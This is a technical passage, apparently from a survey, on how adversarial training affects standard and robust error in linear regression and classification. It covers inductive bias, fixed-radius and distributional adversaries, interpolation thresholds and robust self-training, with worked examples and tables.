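The same kind of harm occurs when the estimator minimizes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which favours solutions with many zeros. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed an example with θ* = (1, 1, 1) and only three possible inputs. With one of their constants set to 0.5, the inputs are

x₁ = (1.5, 1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 1.5), x₃ = (1.5, 0, 1)

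The output is 2.5 for all three inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are perturbations of each other, while x₃ has no perturbations. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ have probabilities 90%, 1% and 9%, and the training set happens to contain only x₁.

The ℓ1 norm is smallest when all the weight is on the first parameter, so the standard estimator is (1.67, 0, 0). It predicts x₃ correctly and is wrong only on the rare x₂. When x₂ is added to the training data, the ℓ1 norm is smallest with all the weight on the second parameter, which x₁ and x₂ share, so the augmented estimator is (0, 2.5, 0). It is right on x₁ and x₂ but predicts 0 for x₃.

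| Estimator | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, (1.67, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 5.69 |
| Augmented, (0, 2.5, 0) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Adding one correct example has moved all the weight to a different parameter, making the standard error nine times as large and the robust error one tenth as large. In a larger version, the inputs repeat these three numbers d times, and x₂ and x₃ become rarer as d grows. With d = 100 and 100 training examples, the training set has a 99% chance of containing only copies of x₁, and in that case the augmented estimator's standard error is 99 times the standard estimator's. The preference for zeros works poorly here because no true parameter is zero.

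Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, used the same kind of analysis to show that deleting a redundant feature can raise error, even without perturbed examples. Suppose the output is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the redundant feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training input is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and output 2. Without s, the minimum-norm interpolant has weights (2, 0, 0). With s, the minimum-norm interpolant instead puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which is equivalent to weights of (2, 2, −2) on the three original features. The second weight is now correct, but the third is further from its true value of 2. If Σ is diagonal, deleting s raises the error exactly when λ₂ is more than three times λ₃.

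Khani and Liang also trained convolutional networks on photographs of celebrities and on online comments. For the photographs, the network predicted whether the person was wearing lipstick, and the removed feature was whether they wore earrings. Removing such features lowered average accuracy, and some groups lost accuracy while others gained. The networks aren't linear, so this is indirect evidence that an unhelpful inductive bias can have similar effects in them.

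### From linear regression to neural networks

Theorem 1 describes one way that correct perturbed examples can raise standard error. Raghunathan and colleagues did not measure v, w or Σ for a neural network, so they did not directly test whether this happens in one. Their main evidence is that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more data, as it must in the theorem once the data span the space. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) also reports that, with well-tuned robust training, all three of its error measures fall as the training set grows, and that a small two-layer network follows the same trends as the linear classifier. Other explanations of the accuracy loss would also predict improvement with more data, so these trends don't show that the mechanism in Theorem 1 is responsible.

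The theorem treats the extra points as chosen in advance, while adversarial training keeps searching for new ones. This makes little difference in linear regression with consistent perturbations. If adversarial training starts at zero and eventually fits every member of every perturbation set, it ends at the minimum-norm interpolant of them all, for the same reason that ordinary gradient descent does. In the three-dimensional example, every nonzero t imposes the same condition, θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The result isn't guaranteed for a neural network, because the order in which perturbations are used in training can affect the final solution.

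Exact fitting is a more serious restriction. Donhauser and colleagues studied noiseless regression with Σ = I and a consistent attacker, comparing the minimum-norm interpolant with ridge regression, both trained on unperturbed data. The interpolant had the lowest standard error, but fitting less exactly with a ridge penalty gave a lower robust error. The attacker exploits the part of the estimate perpendicular to θ*, and the ridge penalty shrinks that part faster than it harms the rest.

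An exact fit can also be bad for standard error. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyzed a noise-free regression in which one strong direction carries the signal and 50,000 weaker ones carry nothing useful. With 500 training examples, the minimum-norm interpolant had a standard error of about 0.25, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The best combination of the training inputs needed only about 15 examples to match that error, but its predictions overshot the training outputs. A single pass of gradient descent with large steps came close to the performance of this best combination. Theorem 1 compares two interpolants, so it doesn't apply to a network that is still far from an exact fit after training, but the large CIFAR-10 networks did fit their training images.

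The theorem also assumes that both estimators use the same features. This holds for infinitely wide networks trained in very small steps, according to *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), but real networks learn their features. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training produces different features from normal training. The two networks then have different Σ and θ*, so the subtraction behind Theorem 1 no longer works.

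The absence of noise also matters, because a perturbed copy of a noisy example repeats its mistaken output, and fitting that copy can spread the mistake to new directions. An attacker who can move inputs a fixed distance in any direction can usually change the correct output of a linear function, which makes it impossible to fit all the perturbations exactly.

A mismatched inductive bias still applies as an explanation in some of these cases. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. They proved that, when the training data allow a perfect robust fit, adversarial training by gradient descent approaches the robust classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent, which changes one parameter at a time, approaches the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In one of their simulations,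 the two methods generalized about equally well without an attacker, but gradient descent did clearly worse under attack.

If both the inputs and the true parameters are mostly zeros, the ℓ1 norm gains an advantage as the attack radius grows. If only the inputs are mostly zeros, the ℓ2 norm is better at every radius. Tsilivis and colleagues measured robust error, while Theorem 1 concerns standard error, but both results depend on which of the many perfect fits the training method selects. They also found signs of this dependence in deep image classifiers, where the choice of training algorithm affected robustness more as the perturbations grew.

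## 2020 to 2026: Linear regression against an adversary with a fixed radius

Theorem 1 covers perturbations that leave the correct output unchanged, but the adversary in most image experiments may move an input anywhere within a fixed distance ε. In linear regression, moving x a distance ε in the direction of θ* changes the correct output by ε‖θ*‖₂, yet the robust error still compares the prediction with the original output. Even the true parameters therefore have a positive robust error.

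Against this adversary, adversarial training shrinks the coefficients. Shrinking suppresses noise but weakens the signal, so it can lower error on ordinary inputs when data are scarce and raise it when data are plentiful. The pattern was the opposite on the noiseless staircase.

### The worst perturbation in closed form

For a neural network, the inner maximization of adversarial training needs a search such as PGD. For a linear model it has an exact solution. Let r = y − xᵀθ be the error of the prediction on the unaltered input. A perturbation δ changes this error to r − δᵀθ. As δ ranges over the ball, δᵀθ takes every value between −ε‖θ‖_dual and ε‖θ‖_dual, where ‖θ‖_dual is the largest value of δᵀθ for a δ of size 1. The attacker picks the end of this range that pushes the prediction further from y, so

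max over δ of (y − (x + δ)ᵀθ)² = (|y − xᵀθ| + ε‖θ‖_dual)²

For an ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is the ordinary length ‖θ‖₂, and the worst perturbation points along θ or directly against it. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the worst perturbation shifts each input coordinate by ε according to the sign of its coefficient, as the fast gradient sign method does. With θ = (3, 4), an error of 1 and ε = 0.1, the squared error under attack is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 for the ℓ2 ball and (1 + 0.7)² = 2.89 for the ℓ∞ ball.

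Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the formula for the ℓ2 ball, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved it for every norm. Multiplying out the square shows why the coefficients shrink:

r² + 2ε|r|·‖θ‖_dual + ε²‖θ‖²_dual

The first term is the normal loss. The other two grow with the size of the coefficients, so minimizing the sum favours smaller ones.

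### The tradeoff with unlimited data

Javanmard and colleagues assumed independent, normally distributed inputs with Σ = I, and outputs y = xᵀθ* plus normal noise of variance σ². The attacker has an ℓ2 ball. The error r is then normally distributed, so the average of |r| is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. This gives both errors exactly:

L_std(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ*‖₂²

L_rob(θ) = L_std(θ) + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖₂ · √L_std(θ) + ε²‖θ‖₂²

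(They also divide both errors by the number of parameters, which only changes the scale.)

The two errors depend on θ only through its length and its distance from θ*. Among vectors of a given length, the one that points along θ* is closest to θ*, so every predictor on the best tradeoff curve has the form cθ* with c between 0 and 1. The table shows the formulas' values when the signal and noise are equally strong (‖θ*‖₂ = σ = 1) and ε = 0.5.

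| Predictor | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| θ* | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9θ* | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8θ* | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7θ* | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.6θ* | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52θ* | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 (always predicts zero) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most robust predictor is about 0.52θ*. Even always predicting zero is slightly more robust than using the true parameters, θ*. No amount of data or computing power gives a linear predictor with both a standard error of 1 and a robust error below 2.05. But most of the possible gain in robustness requires only a small increase in standard error. Shrinking θ* by 10% raises the standard error by only 0.01 and lowers the robust error by 0.11, while going from 0.6θ* to 0.52θ* raises the standard error by 0.07 and lowers the robust error by less than 0.01.

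When the features have variance 1, an attacker with an ε of 0.5 moves the prediction by ε‖θ‖₂, which is half the standard deviation of the predictions across inputs, whatever the number of features. With 1,000 features, a typical input has a length of about 32, so the perturbation is small relative to the input. It still has a large effect because the attacker puts all of it in the one direction that affects the prediction.

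With noise, shrinking θ* slightly always improves robustness, however small ε is, because shrinking it by a small fraction t raises the standard error only in proportion to t², while the attacker's contribution falls in proportion to t. Without noise, θ* makes no errors on unaltered inputs, and shrinking it creates errors in proportion to t that the attacker can enlarge. Shrinking therefore raises the robust error unless ε is big enough. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives the thresholds. With Σ = I and no noise, θ* is the most robust predictor up to ε = √(2/π), about 0.80. From ε = √(π/2), about 1.25, the most robust predictor is zero. Between these thresholds, there is a tradeoff. At ε = 1, the most robust predictor is ½θ*, which raises the standard error from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the robust error from 1 to 0.90.

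These thresholds change when some inputs vary much less than others. If Σ is diagonal with entries λⱼ, the lower threshold becomes

√(2/π) · √( Σⱼ θⱼ*² / Σⱼ (θⱼ*²/λⱼ) )

If two inputs have variances 1 and 0.01 and equal true parameters, the threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.11. Shrinking the second input's coefficient barely affects the standard error, but that coefficient helps the attacker as much as the first one does, so adversarial training starts to shrink it at a smaller radius. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem were vulnerable for a similar reason.

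### An adversary that shifts the whole distribution

The attacker so far has had the same budget for every input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has an average budget instead. It may change the distribution of the inputs in any way that moves them by a mean squared distance of at most ε². This is a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The robust error becomes

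L_rob(θ) = (√L_std(θ) + ε‖θ‖₂)²

The factor of 0.80 disappears because the attacker can now perturb inputs that the model predicts well by less and those with large errors by more. With the same signal, noise and ε = 0.5, the robust error of θ* is 2.25 instead of 2.05. The most robust predictor is 0.42θ*, with a standard error of 1.33 and a robust error of 1.87. A stronger attacker therefore causes more shrinkage and higher error on ordinary inputs.

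Mehrabi and colleagues also allowed the inputs to be correlated. The best predictors are either zero or (Σ + γI)⁻¹E[yx], where γ depends on ε and on how much weight the designer gives to each error. This is the formula for ridge regression with unlimited data. In an example with ten inputs and ε = 1, the correlation between inputs fell with the distance between their positions. Raising the correlation first increased both errors of the most robust predictor and then reduced them, so greater correlation does not always make the tradeoff worse.

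A more flexible model didn't remove the tradeoff either. Mehrabi and colleagues fitted quadratic functions of ten inputs with two-layer networks whose first layer was fixed at random values. They used an approximation to the robust error that is valid for small ε. As they widened the network from 250 to 1,000 units, standard and robust error both fell, but the range of the tradeoff between them stayed about the same.

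### Few samples and many samples

With a finite training set, normal training no longer finds θ*, which changes how it compares with adversarial training. Javanmard and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of parameters d grow together, with n/d fixed. The adversarial loss depends on all n × d random inputs, but they used a theorem about random Gaussian matrices to reduce the problem to an optimization over five numbers. Its solution gives the standard and robust errors in the limit. Simulations with 1,000 parameters closely matched the predictions.

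They trained at various radii, with ‖θ*‖₂ = σ as before. With fewer examples than parameters, standard error fell as the training radius grew from zero to moderate values, most steeply when n/d was just below 1. With somewhat more examples than parameters, adversarial training still helped, but less. At ten examples per parameter, standard error stayed nearly level at first as the radius grew, then rose quickly.

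Ordinary least squares shows why. With Σ = I and more examples than parameters, noise in the outputs puts its estimate at an expected squared distance of about σ²/(n/d − 1) from θ*. If we multiply the estimate by c, the noise contributes c² times as much, but the estimate also misses (1 − c) of the signal. Adversarial training doesn't shrink all directions equally, as this scaling does, but the calculation shows how much there is to gain from shrinking. The table gives the squared distance from θ* for ‖θ*‖₂ = σ = 1. This is the part of the standard error that a better estimate could remove.

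| Examples per parameter | Least squares | Best c | Least squares times c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With two examples per parameter, halving every coefficient halves this part of the error. With ten examples per parameter, the best amount of shrinkage reduces it by only 0.01, and much stronger shrinkage increases it. The best amount keeps falling as data accumulate, but the adversary's radius stays fixed. With unlimited data, the coefficients from adversarial training at ε = 0.5 approach 0.52θ*, which is a squared distance of 0.23 from θ*, while the squared distance for least squares approaches zero.

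More data helps adversarial training reach the best tradeoff between ordinary and adversarial error, but doesn't remove the tradeoff. Javanmard and colleagues proved that, as n/d grows, the predictors obtained by varying the training radius approach the best possible tradeoff curve. Reaching a given point on that curve may require a training radius different from the attack radius.

### Why this does not contradict the noiseless result

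In the staircase example, adversarial training did harm when data were scarce and caught up with standard training as the data grew. Here it helps when data are scarce but still does harm with unlimited data. Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions.

Javanmard and colleagues assumed Σ = I. In that case, Theorem 1 guarantees that correct extra points can't raise the standard error of a minimum-norm interpolant, so the mechanism behind the staircase is absent. The error rises here because the perturbations aren't consistent, so θ* doesn't minimize the robust error even when we know the distribution exactly. If the perturbations were consistent, standard and adversarial training would both target θ*.

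With few examples, adversarial training helps by reducing the effect of noise, as it did on the flat staircase, where it averaged noisy observations. In a noiseless regression with more examples than parameters, least squares already recovers θ* exactly, so shrinking the estimate can only make the predictions worse.

Experiments on images partly support each model. Tsipras and colleagues saw a benefit from adversarial training on small training sets, as noisy regression would suggest. But if CIFAR-10 behaved like regression against a fixed radius, we'd expect the loss of accuracy to grow towards a limit as the training set expanded. In Raghunathan and colleagues' subsampling experiment, it shrank. This favours their account for CIFAR-10, where perturbations too small to see rarely if ever change the correct label, whereas a shift along θ* in regression changes the correct output.

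### When adversarial training changes nothing

The results above are for the limit of very large problems. For a particular training set with more parameters than examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found something sharper. If the training inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolant itself for every radius up to a threshold, and for no radius above it. For an ℓ2 attacker, we can write the threshold as

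ε̄ = ‖θ̂‖₂ / (n · max over i of |aᵢ|), where a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The interpolant is a weighted sum of the training inputs, θ̂ = Xᵀa, where aᵢ is the weight on the i-th input. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, adversarial training returns the interpolant with the smallest ℓ1 norm when the attack radius is below a similar threshold.

For example, suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with outputs 3 and 4. The minimum-norm interpolant is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and weights 3 and 4, so the threshold is 5/(2 × 4) = 0.625. Up to that radius, adversarial training gives the same answer as normal training. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that the answer is zero exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁. In this example that is 5/7, or about 0.71, so all the shrinkage takes place between 0.625 and 0.71.

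The middle term of the expanded loss, 2ε|r|·‖θ‖, causes this abrupt behaviour. A small error r on a training example raises the loss in proportion to |r|, while the smaller coefficients it allows lower the loss in proportion to how much they shrink. When ε is small, the increase outweighs the reduction, so every training error stays at exactly zero. In ridge regression, an error adds r² to the loss, which is negligible when r is tiny, so even the weakest ridge penalty moves the solution slightly off the data. The ridge solution reaches the interpolant only in the limit of no penalty.

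Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed the threshold in simulations with 60 examples and 200 parameters. As they reduced the radius, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted point for adversarial training, while it declined smoothly for ridge regression.

In the three-parameter example, adversarial training against a small enough ℓ2 ball leaves the standard error unchanged. The only training input was (0, 0, 1), with output 1, and the threshold for a single example is the length of its input, so ε̄ = 1. For any smaller radius, training returns the standard estimator, (0, 0, 1), whose standard error is 1. When the perturbation set contained only multiples of (1, 1, −1), fitting it raised the standard error to 2.75. The ball contains small multiples of (1, 1, −1) too, but it also contains shifts that would require different outputs, so training can't fit them all and returns the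 shortest interpolant instead. Training against the ball therefore avoids the increase in standard error, but it gives no added protection, since the standard estimator is as vulnerable to the original, consistent attack as before.

### Reconciling the threshold with the falling curves

If adversarial training returns the same interpolant for every ε below ε̄, its standard error is constant over that range. In the limit studied by Javanmard and colleagues, however, the standard error of overparameterized regression falls as ε rises from zero.

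The likely explanation is the size of the problem. The threshold depends on the largest of the n weights aᵢ. For independent normal inputs, the weights are roughly normal, so the largest grows like √(2 ln n). With n/d fixed, the threshold therefore shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. By a rough calculation with equal signal and noise, ε̄ is about 0.24 for 500 examples and 1,000 parameters, and still about 0.16 for 500,000 examples and a million parameters. In any problem of realistic size, the curve should begin with a flat stretch, which disappears only as n and d go to infinity.

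Just above the threshold, the model first stops fitting the training example with the largest weight. In the case with outputs 3 and 4, this is the second training example. So the first examples that adversarial training stops fitting are typically those that force the largest coefficients. In noisy data, these are often the examples with unusual noise.

The same threshold may explain a shift that Javanmard and colleagues observed in double descent. In double descent, test error rises to a peak as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further. With normal training, the peak is at one parameter per example. As the training radius increased, the peak moved to more parameters per example. In simulations with 60 examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ε̄ rises with the number of parameters, so a model trained at a larger radius needs more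 parameters to fit the data exactly.

### The resemblance to ridge regression and the lasso

Above the threshold, adversarial training behaves much like ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods for shrinking coefficients. Ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖θ‖₂² to the squared error, and the lasso adds a multiple of ‖θ‖₁, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The expanded adversarial loss contains similar penalties, but its middle term also depends on the average training error |r|.

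In some cases this dependence disappears. Suppose every output is positive, each input feature averages zero over the training set, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. Then |r| = y − xᵀθ for every example, and the average of |r| equals the average output, whatever θ is. The penalty then depends only on the size of θ. Ribeiro and colleagues used this argument to prove that, under these conditions, adversarial training gives the same solution as ridge regression for an ℓ2 attacker and the lasso for an ℓ∞ attacker, with a suitable penalty. When the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate but doesn't need positive outputs.

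An earlier paper from the same group, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), compared the methods on medical data from 442 people with diabetes, using ten measurements to predict how the disease would progress. As the penalty grew, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training followed almost the same paths as the lasso's, including the zeros. The ℓ2 version resembled ridge regression until the radius reached about 0.3, where all the coefficients dropped to zero together, whereas ridge coefficients only approach zero gradually. The paper notes that Xing and colleagues had pointed out the similarity to the lasso and proposed adding an explicit ℓ1 penalty to the adversarial loss to improve generalization.

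Adversarial training can therefore be a reasonable way to improve predictions on ordinary inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genes and chose the best radius or penalty for each method. With 1,000 genetic features, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso both had clearly lower test error than the interpolant with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The advantage faded as they added more features.

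They also proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso. To guarantee a low prediction error on the training inputs, the lasso's penalty has to be proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. The corresponding adversarial radius is proportional to √(ln d / n) and doesn't depend on the noise level, because the middle term of the loss already scales with the errors.

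Under this formula, the radius that guarantees accurate predictions shrinks as data accumulate. With a hundred times as many examples, it is a tenth as large. But a radius chosen to match an attacker's abilities stays the same, so with enough data it becomes too large to give the lowest error on ordinary inputs.

### What happens during training

The equivalence with ridge regression concerns the final solution. Sabelli studied how training gets there, using stochastic gradient descent in which every step draws a new example. In high dimensions, the average step of ℓ2 adversarial training is the same as a step of ridge regression whose step size and penalty keep changing. Both depend on one ratio,

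q = ‖θ‖₂ / √L_std(θ)

The step size is multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·εq, and the ridge penalty is

(ε² + √(2/π)·ε/q) / (1 + √(2/π)·εq)

With ε = 0.5, the penalty is about 4.1 when q = 0.1, 0.46 when q = 1 and 0.06 when q = 10. When the model's errors are large compared with its coefficients, training mostly shrinks the coefficients. When the model predicts well, the penalty nearly disappears and the steps grow, reaching about five times their normal size at q = 10.

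If q converges, as it did in Sabelli's simulations, training ends near the ridge solution (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ*, where λ is the final value of the penalty. The coefficient in an input direction with variance λⱼ shrinks to a fraction λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) of its true value. With λ = 0.1, this fraction is 91% for a direction of variance 1 and 9% for one of variance 0.01. Shrinking the coefficient in a low-variance direction adds little standard error, which limits the damage when variance differs across directions.

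Sabelli also found that adversarial training is harder to tune. In noiseless least squares, a small enough constant step size brings the estimate closer to the solution at every stage. With an adversary, no constant step size guarantees this, because the large errors on perturbed inputs don't vanish at the optimum and keep disturbing the estimate. Some of the measured loss of accuracy could therefore come from the step size rather than the adversarial objective.

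### When robust error rises too

So far, the loss of standard accuracy has come with some gain in robustness. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy without improving robustness, and the simplest cause is a training radius that is too large. In the noiseless regression with Σ = I and ‖θ*‖₂ = 1, the true parameters have a robust error of 0.25 at ε = 0.5. With unlimited data, training at a radius of 1.25 or more returns the zero vector, which has a robust error of 1.

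Too little data is another cause. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proved that, in a noiseless linear classification problem with few examples, adversarial training can give lower robust accuracy than normal training. The attacks it studied directly reduce the information about the class, as covering part of an object in a photograph does. With enough examples, adversarial training helped against the same attacks.

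Fitting noisy data exactly can also harm robustness, whichever method does the fitting. Donhauser and colleagues had compared one particular interpolant with ridge regression. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a result for every interpolating method, including neural networks, when the true function is smooth and the outputs contain normal noise. Without an attacker, the best interpolating methods learn as fast, up to a constant factor, as the best methods of any kind. With an attacker of radius ε, the interpolating methods have an extra error of about

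E[ largest squared noise among the training examples within ε of the new input ]

The attacker can move the new input onto the nearby training example with the worst noise, where an interpolant has to reproduce that noise. If at least one training example is typically within reach, the robust error no longer goes to zero as data accumulate. With many examples in reach, it grows like the logarithm of their number, and always predicting zero does better. More data increases the robust error because each new example gives the attacker another noisy point to choose from.

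Peng and Yang also found how loosely a method has to fit the training examples to avoid this. Allowing errors of up to a constant times √(ln n) is enough. For normal noise, that limit is about as large as the noise in the most extreme outputs.

They illustrated the effect by estimating the curve x³ − x from 80 noisy observations with x between −2 and 2. The table gives the median loss against the true curve over 100 repetitions.

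| Method | Fit to the training outputs | Loss, no attack | Loss, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Loose | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

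The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack, since they differ only at the 80 training points. The attacker can reach about two of those points from a typical input, which is enough to make the third method's loss three times the first's. The network's results vary a lot between repetitions, but it was also the least accurate method without an attack.

Below the threshold ε̄, adversarial training in linear regression returns an interpolant. If the outputs are noisy, it fits all the noise that normal training fits and gains no robustness. Peng and Yang report that Hao and Zhang (2024) proved that the minimum-norm interpolant's error on ordinary inputs can approach the best possible while its robust error grows without limit, so a model whose overfitting is harmless there may be very easy to attack.

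Peng and Yang conclude that nearly interpolating neural networks can't achieve the best possible robustness, whatever their architecture. The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. The extra error depends on how many training examples lie within the attacker's reach, because the attacker exploits a wrongly fitted example by moving an input onto it. In high dimensions, there may be none within reach. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, the expected number of training images within 0.031 of a new one would be 50,000 × 0.062³⁰⁷², which is less than 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰. Real photographs are far more clustered, but Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes were always much further apart than the attack radius.

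## 2019 to 2020: Robust self-training and its guarantee

If limited data cause the loss of accuracy, more data should help, but labeling new examples by hand is expensive. Robust self-training (RST) uses unlabeled inputs instead. A normally trained model labels them, and a second model is then trained robustly on both the original and the newly labeled data. Researchers developed RST to raise robust accuracy, and Raghunathan and colleagues later proved that in noiseless linear regression it also keeps standard error from rising.

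### Why robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes with normal distributions centred on μ and −μ. There are d features, μ has length √d, and each feature's standard deviation is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker of radius ε, a simple method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. No method can do much better, because with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any method is about one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

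The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly always black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy. On MNIST, adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the training data it needed to become robust.

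In 2019, four groups independently showed that most of the extra examples don't need labels. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proved that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to ε²√d are enough for the normal distributions above. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a similar result in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* for harder versions of the problem, where even standard accuracy requires many labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues derived bounds for more general problems in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*.

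To see how self-training works, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean 1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.25. A linear classifier that takes its weights from one labelled example is about 84% accurate without an attack and 16% accurate under attack. Its predictions then serve as pseudo-labels for 100 new inputs. Multiplying each input by its pseudo-label and averaging the results gives the weights of a second classifier, which is more than 99% accurate both with and without an attack.

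The second classifier is much better because errors in the pseudo-labels mostly cancel. Each correct pseudo-label adds μ to the sum and each wrong one subtracts it, so with 84 right and 16 wrong, the average is 0.68μ plus noise. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so shrinking μ to 0.68μ doesn't change the predictions. The noise can change the direction, but it shrinks as we average over more inputs.

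### The procedure and its four losses

RST has three steps.

1. Train a model normally on the labelled data.
2. Use this model to give a pseudo-label to every unlabelled input, without perturbing the input.
3. Train a new model robustly on the labelled and pseudo-labelled data together.

Raghunathan and colleagues write the loss in the third step as a weighted sum of four parts:

α · (standard loss on labelled data) + β · (robust loss on labelled data)

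+ γ · (standard loss on pseudo-labelled data) + λ · (robust loss on pseudo-labelled data)

Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the standard and robust losses equally in their main CIFAR-10 experiments with PGD, and gave the pseudo-labelled images 90% of the total weight.

Uesato and colleagues developed nearly the same procedure under the name unsupervised adversarial training. They also tried a version that drops the fixed pseudo-labels and only penalizes the model for changing its prediction when an unlabelled input changes. They got their best results by combining the two.

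### The guarantee in noiseless regression

In noiseless linear regression, the true parameters θ* make three of the four losses zero, because they fit the labelled data exactly and their predictions don't change under consistent perturbations of any input, labelled or unlabelled. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore turn these three losses into exact constraints and minimize only the fourth, the standard loss on pseudo-labelled data. Because the pseudo-labels may be wrong, they rewrite the robust loss on unlabelled inputs to measure only changes in the prediction.

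Let θ₀ be the estimator that made the pseudo-labels. It can be any interpolant of the labelled data, including the standard estimator. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, RST solves

minimize (θ − θ₀)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ₀)

subject to Xθ = y, and (x′ − x)ᵀθ = 0 for every input x and every x′ in T(x)

Among the estimators that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under any of the perturbations, RST finds the θ that minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and those of θ₀. Because RST measures distance with Σ instead of ordinary length, it avoids the mismatch that made correct extra points harmful.

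Theorem 2 of Raghunathan and colleagues states that

L_std(θ̂_rst) ≤ L_std(θ₀) and L_rob(θ̂_rst) = L_std(θ̂_rst)

Their proof is algebraic, and it swaps the definitions of two matrices, though the result is correct. A geometric proof is shorter. Let C be the set of parameter vectors that satisfy all the constraints. These are linear equations, so C is flat, like a line or a plane, and it contains θ*. RST picks the point of C closest to θ₀, with distances measured by Σ. The shortest path from a point to a flat set meets the set at a right angle, so θ₀, θ̂_rst and θ* form a right triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem,

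L_std(θ₀) = E[ (xᵀθ₀ − xᵀθ̂_rst)² ] + L_std(θ̂_rst)

The first term on the right can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It also shows that standard error falls by exactly the average squared disagreement between RST and the estimator that supplied its pseudo-labels.

The second part holds because a perturbation changes neither RST's prediction nor the correct output. The squared error is therefore the same at every member of T(x), so the worst-case error is no higher than the error on the unaltered input.

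### The three-parameter example again

In the earlier example, θ* = (1, 0, 1), Σ = diag(1, 10, 1), the training input is (0, 0, 1), and the perturbations are multiples of (1, 1, −1). The constraints require θ₃ = 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. If the standard estimator (0, 0, 1) makes the pseudo-labels, RST minimizes θ₁² + 10θ₂² under these constraints. Because the coefficient on θ₂² is ten times the coefficient on θ₁², θ₂ is a tenth of θ₁ at the minimum.

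| Estimator | Parameters | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.60 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| RST | (10/11, 1/11, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

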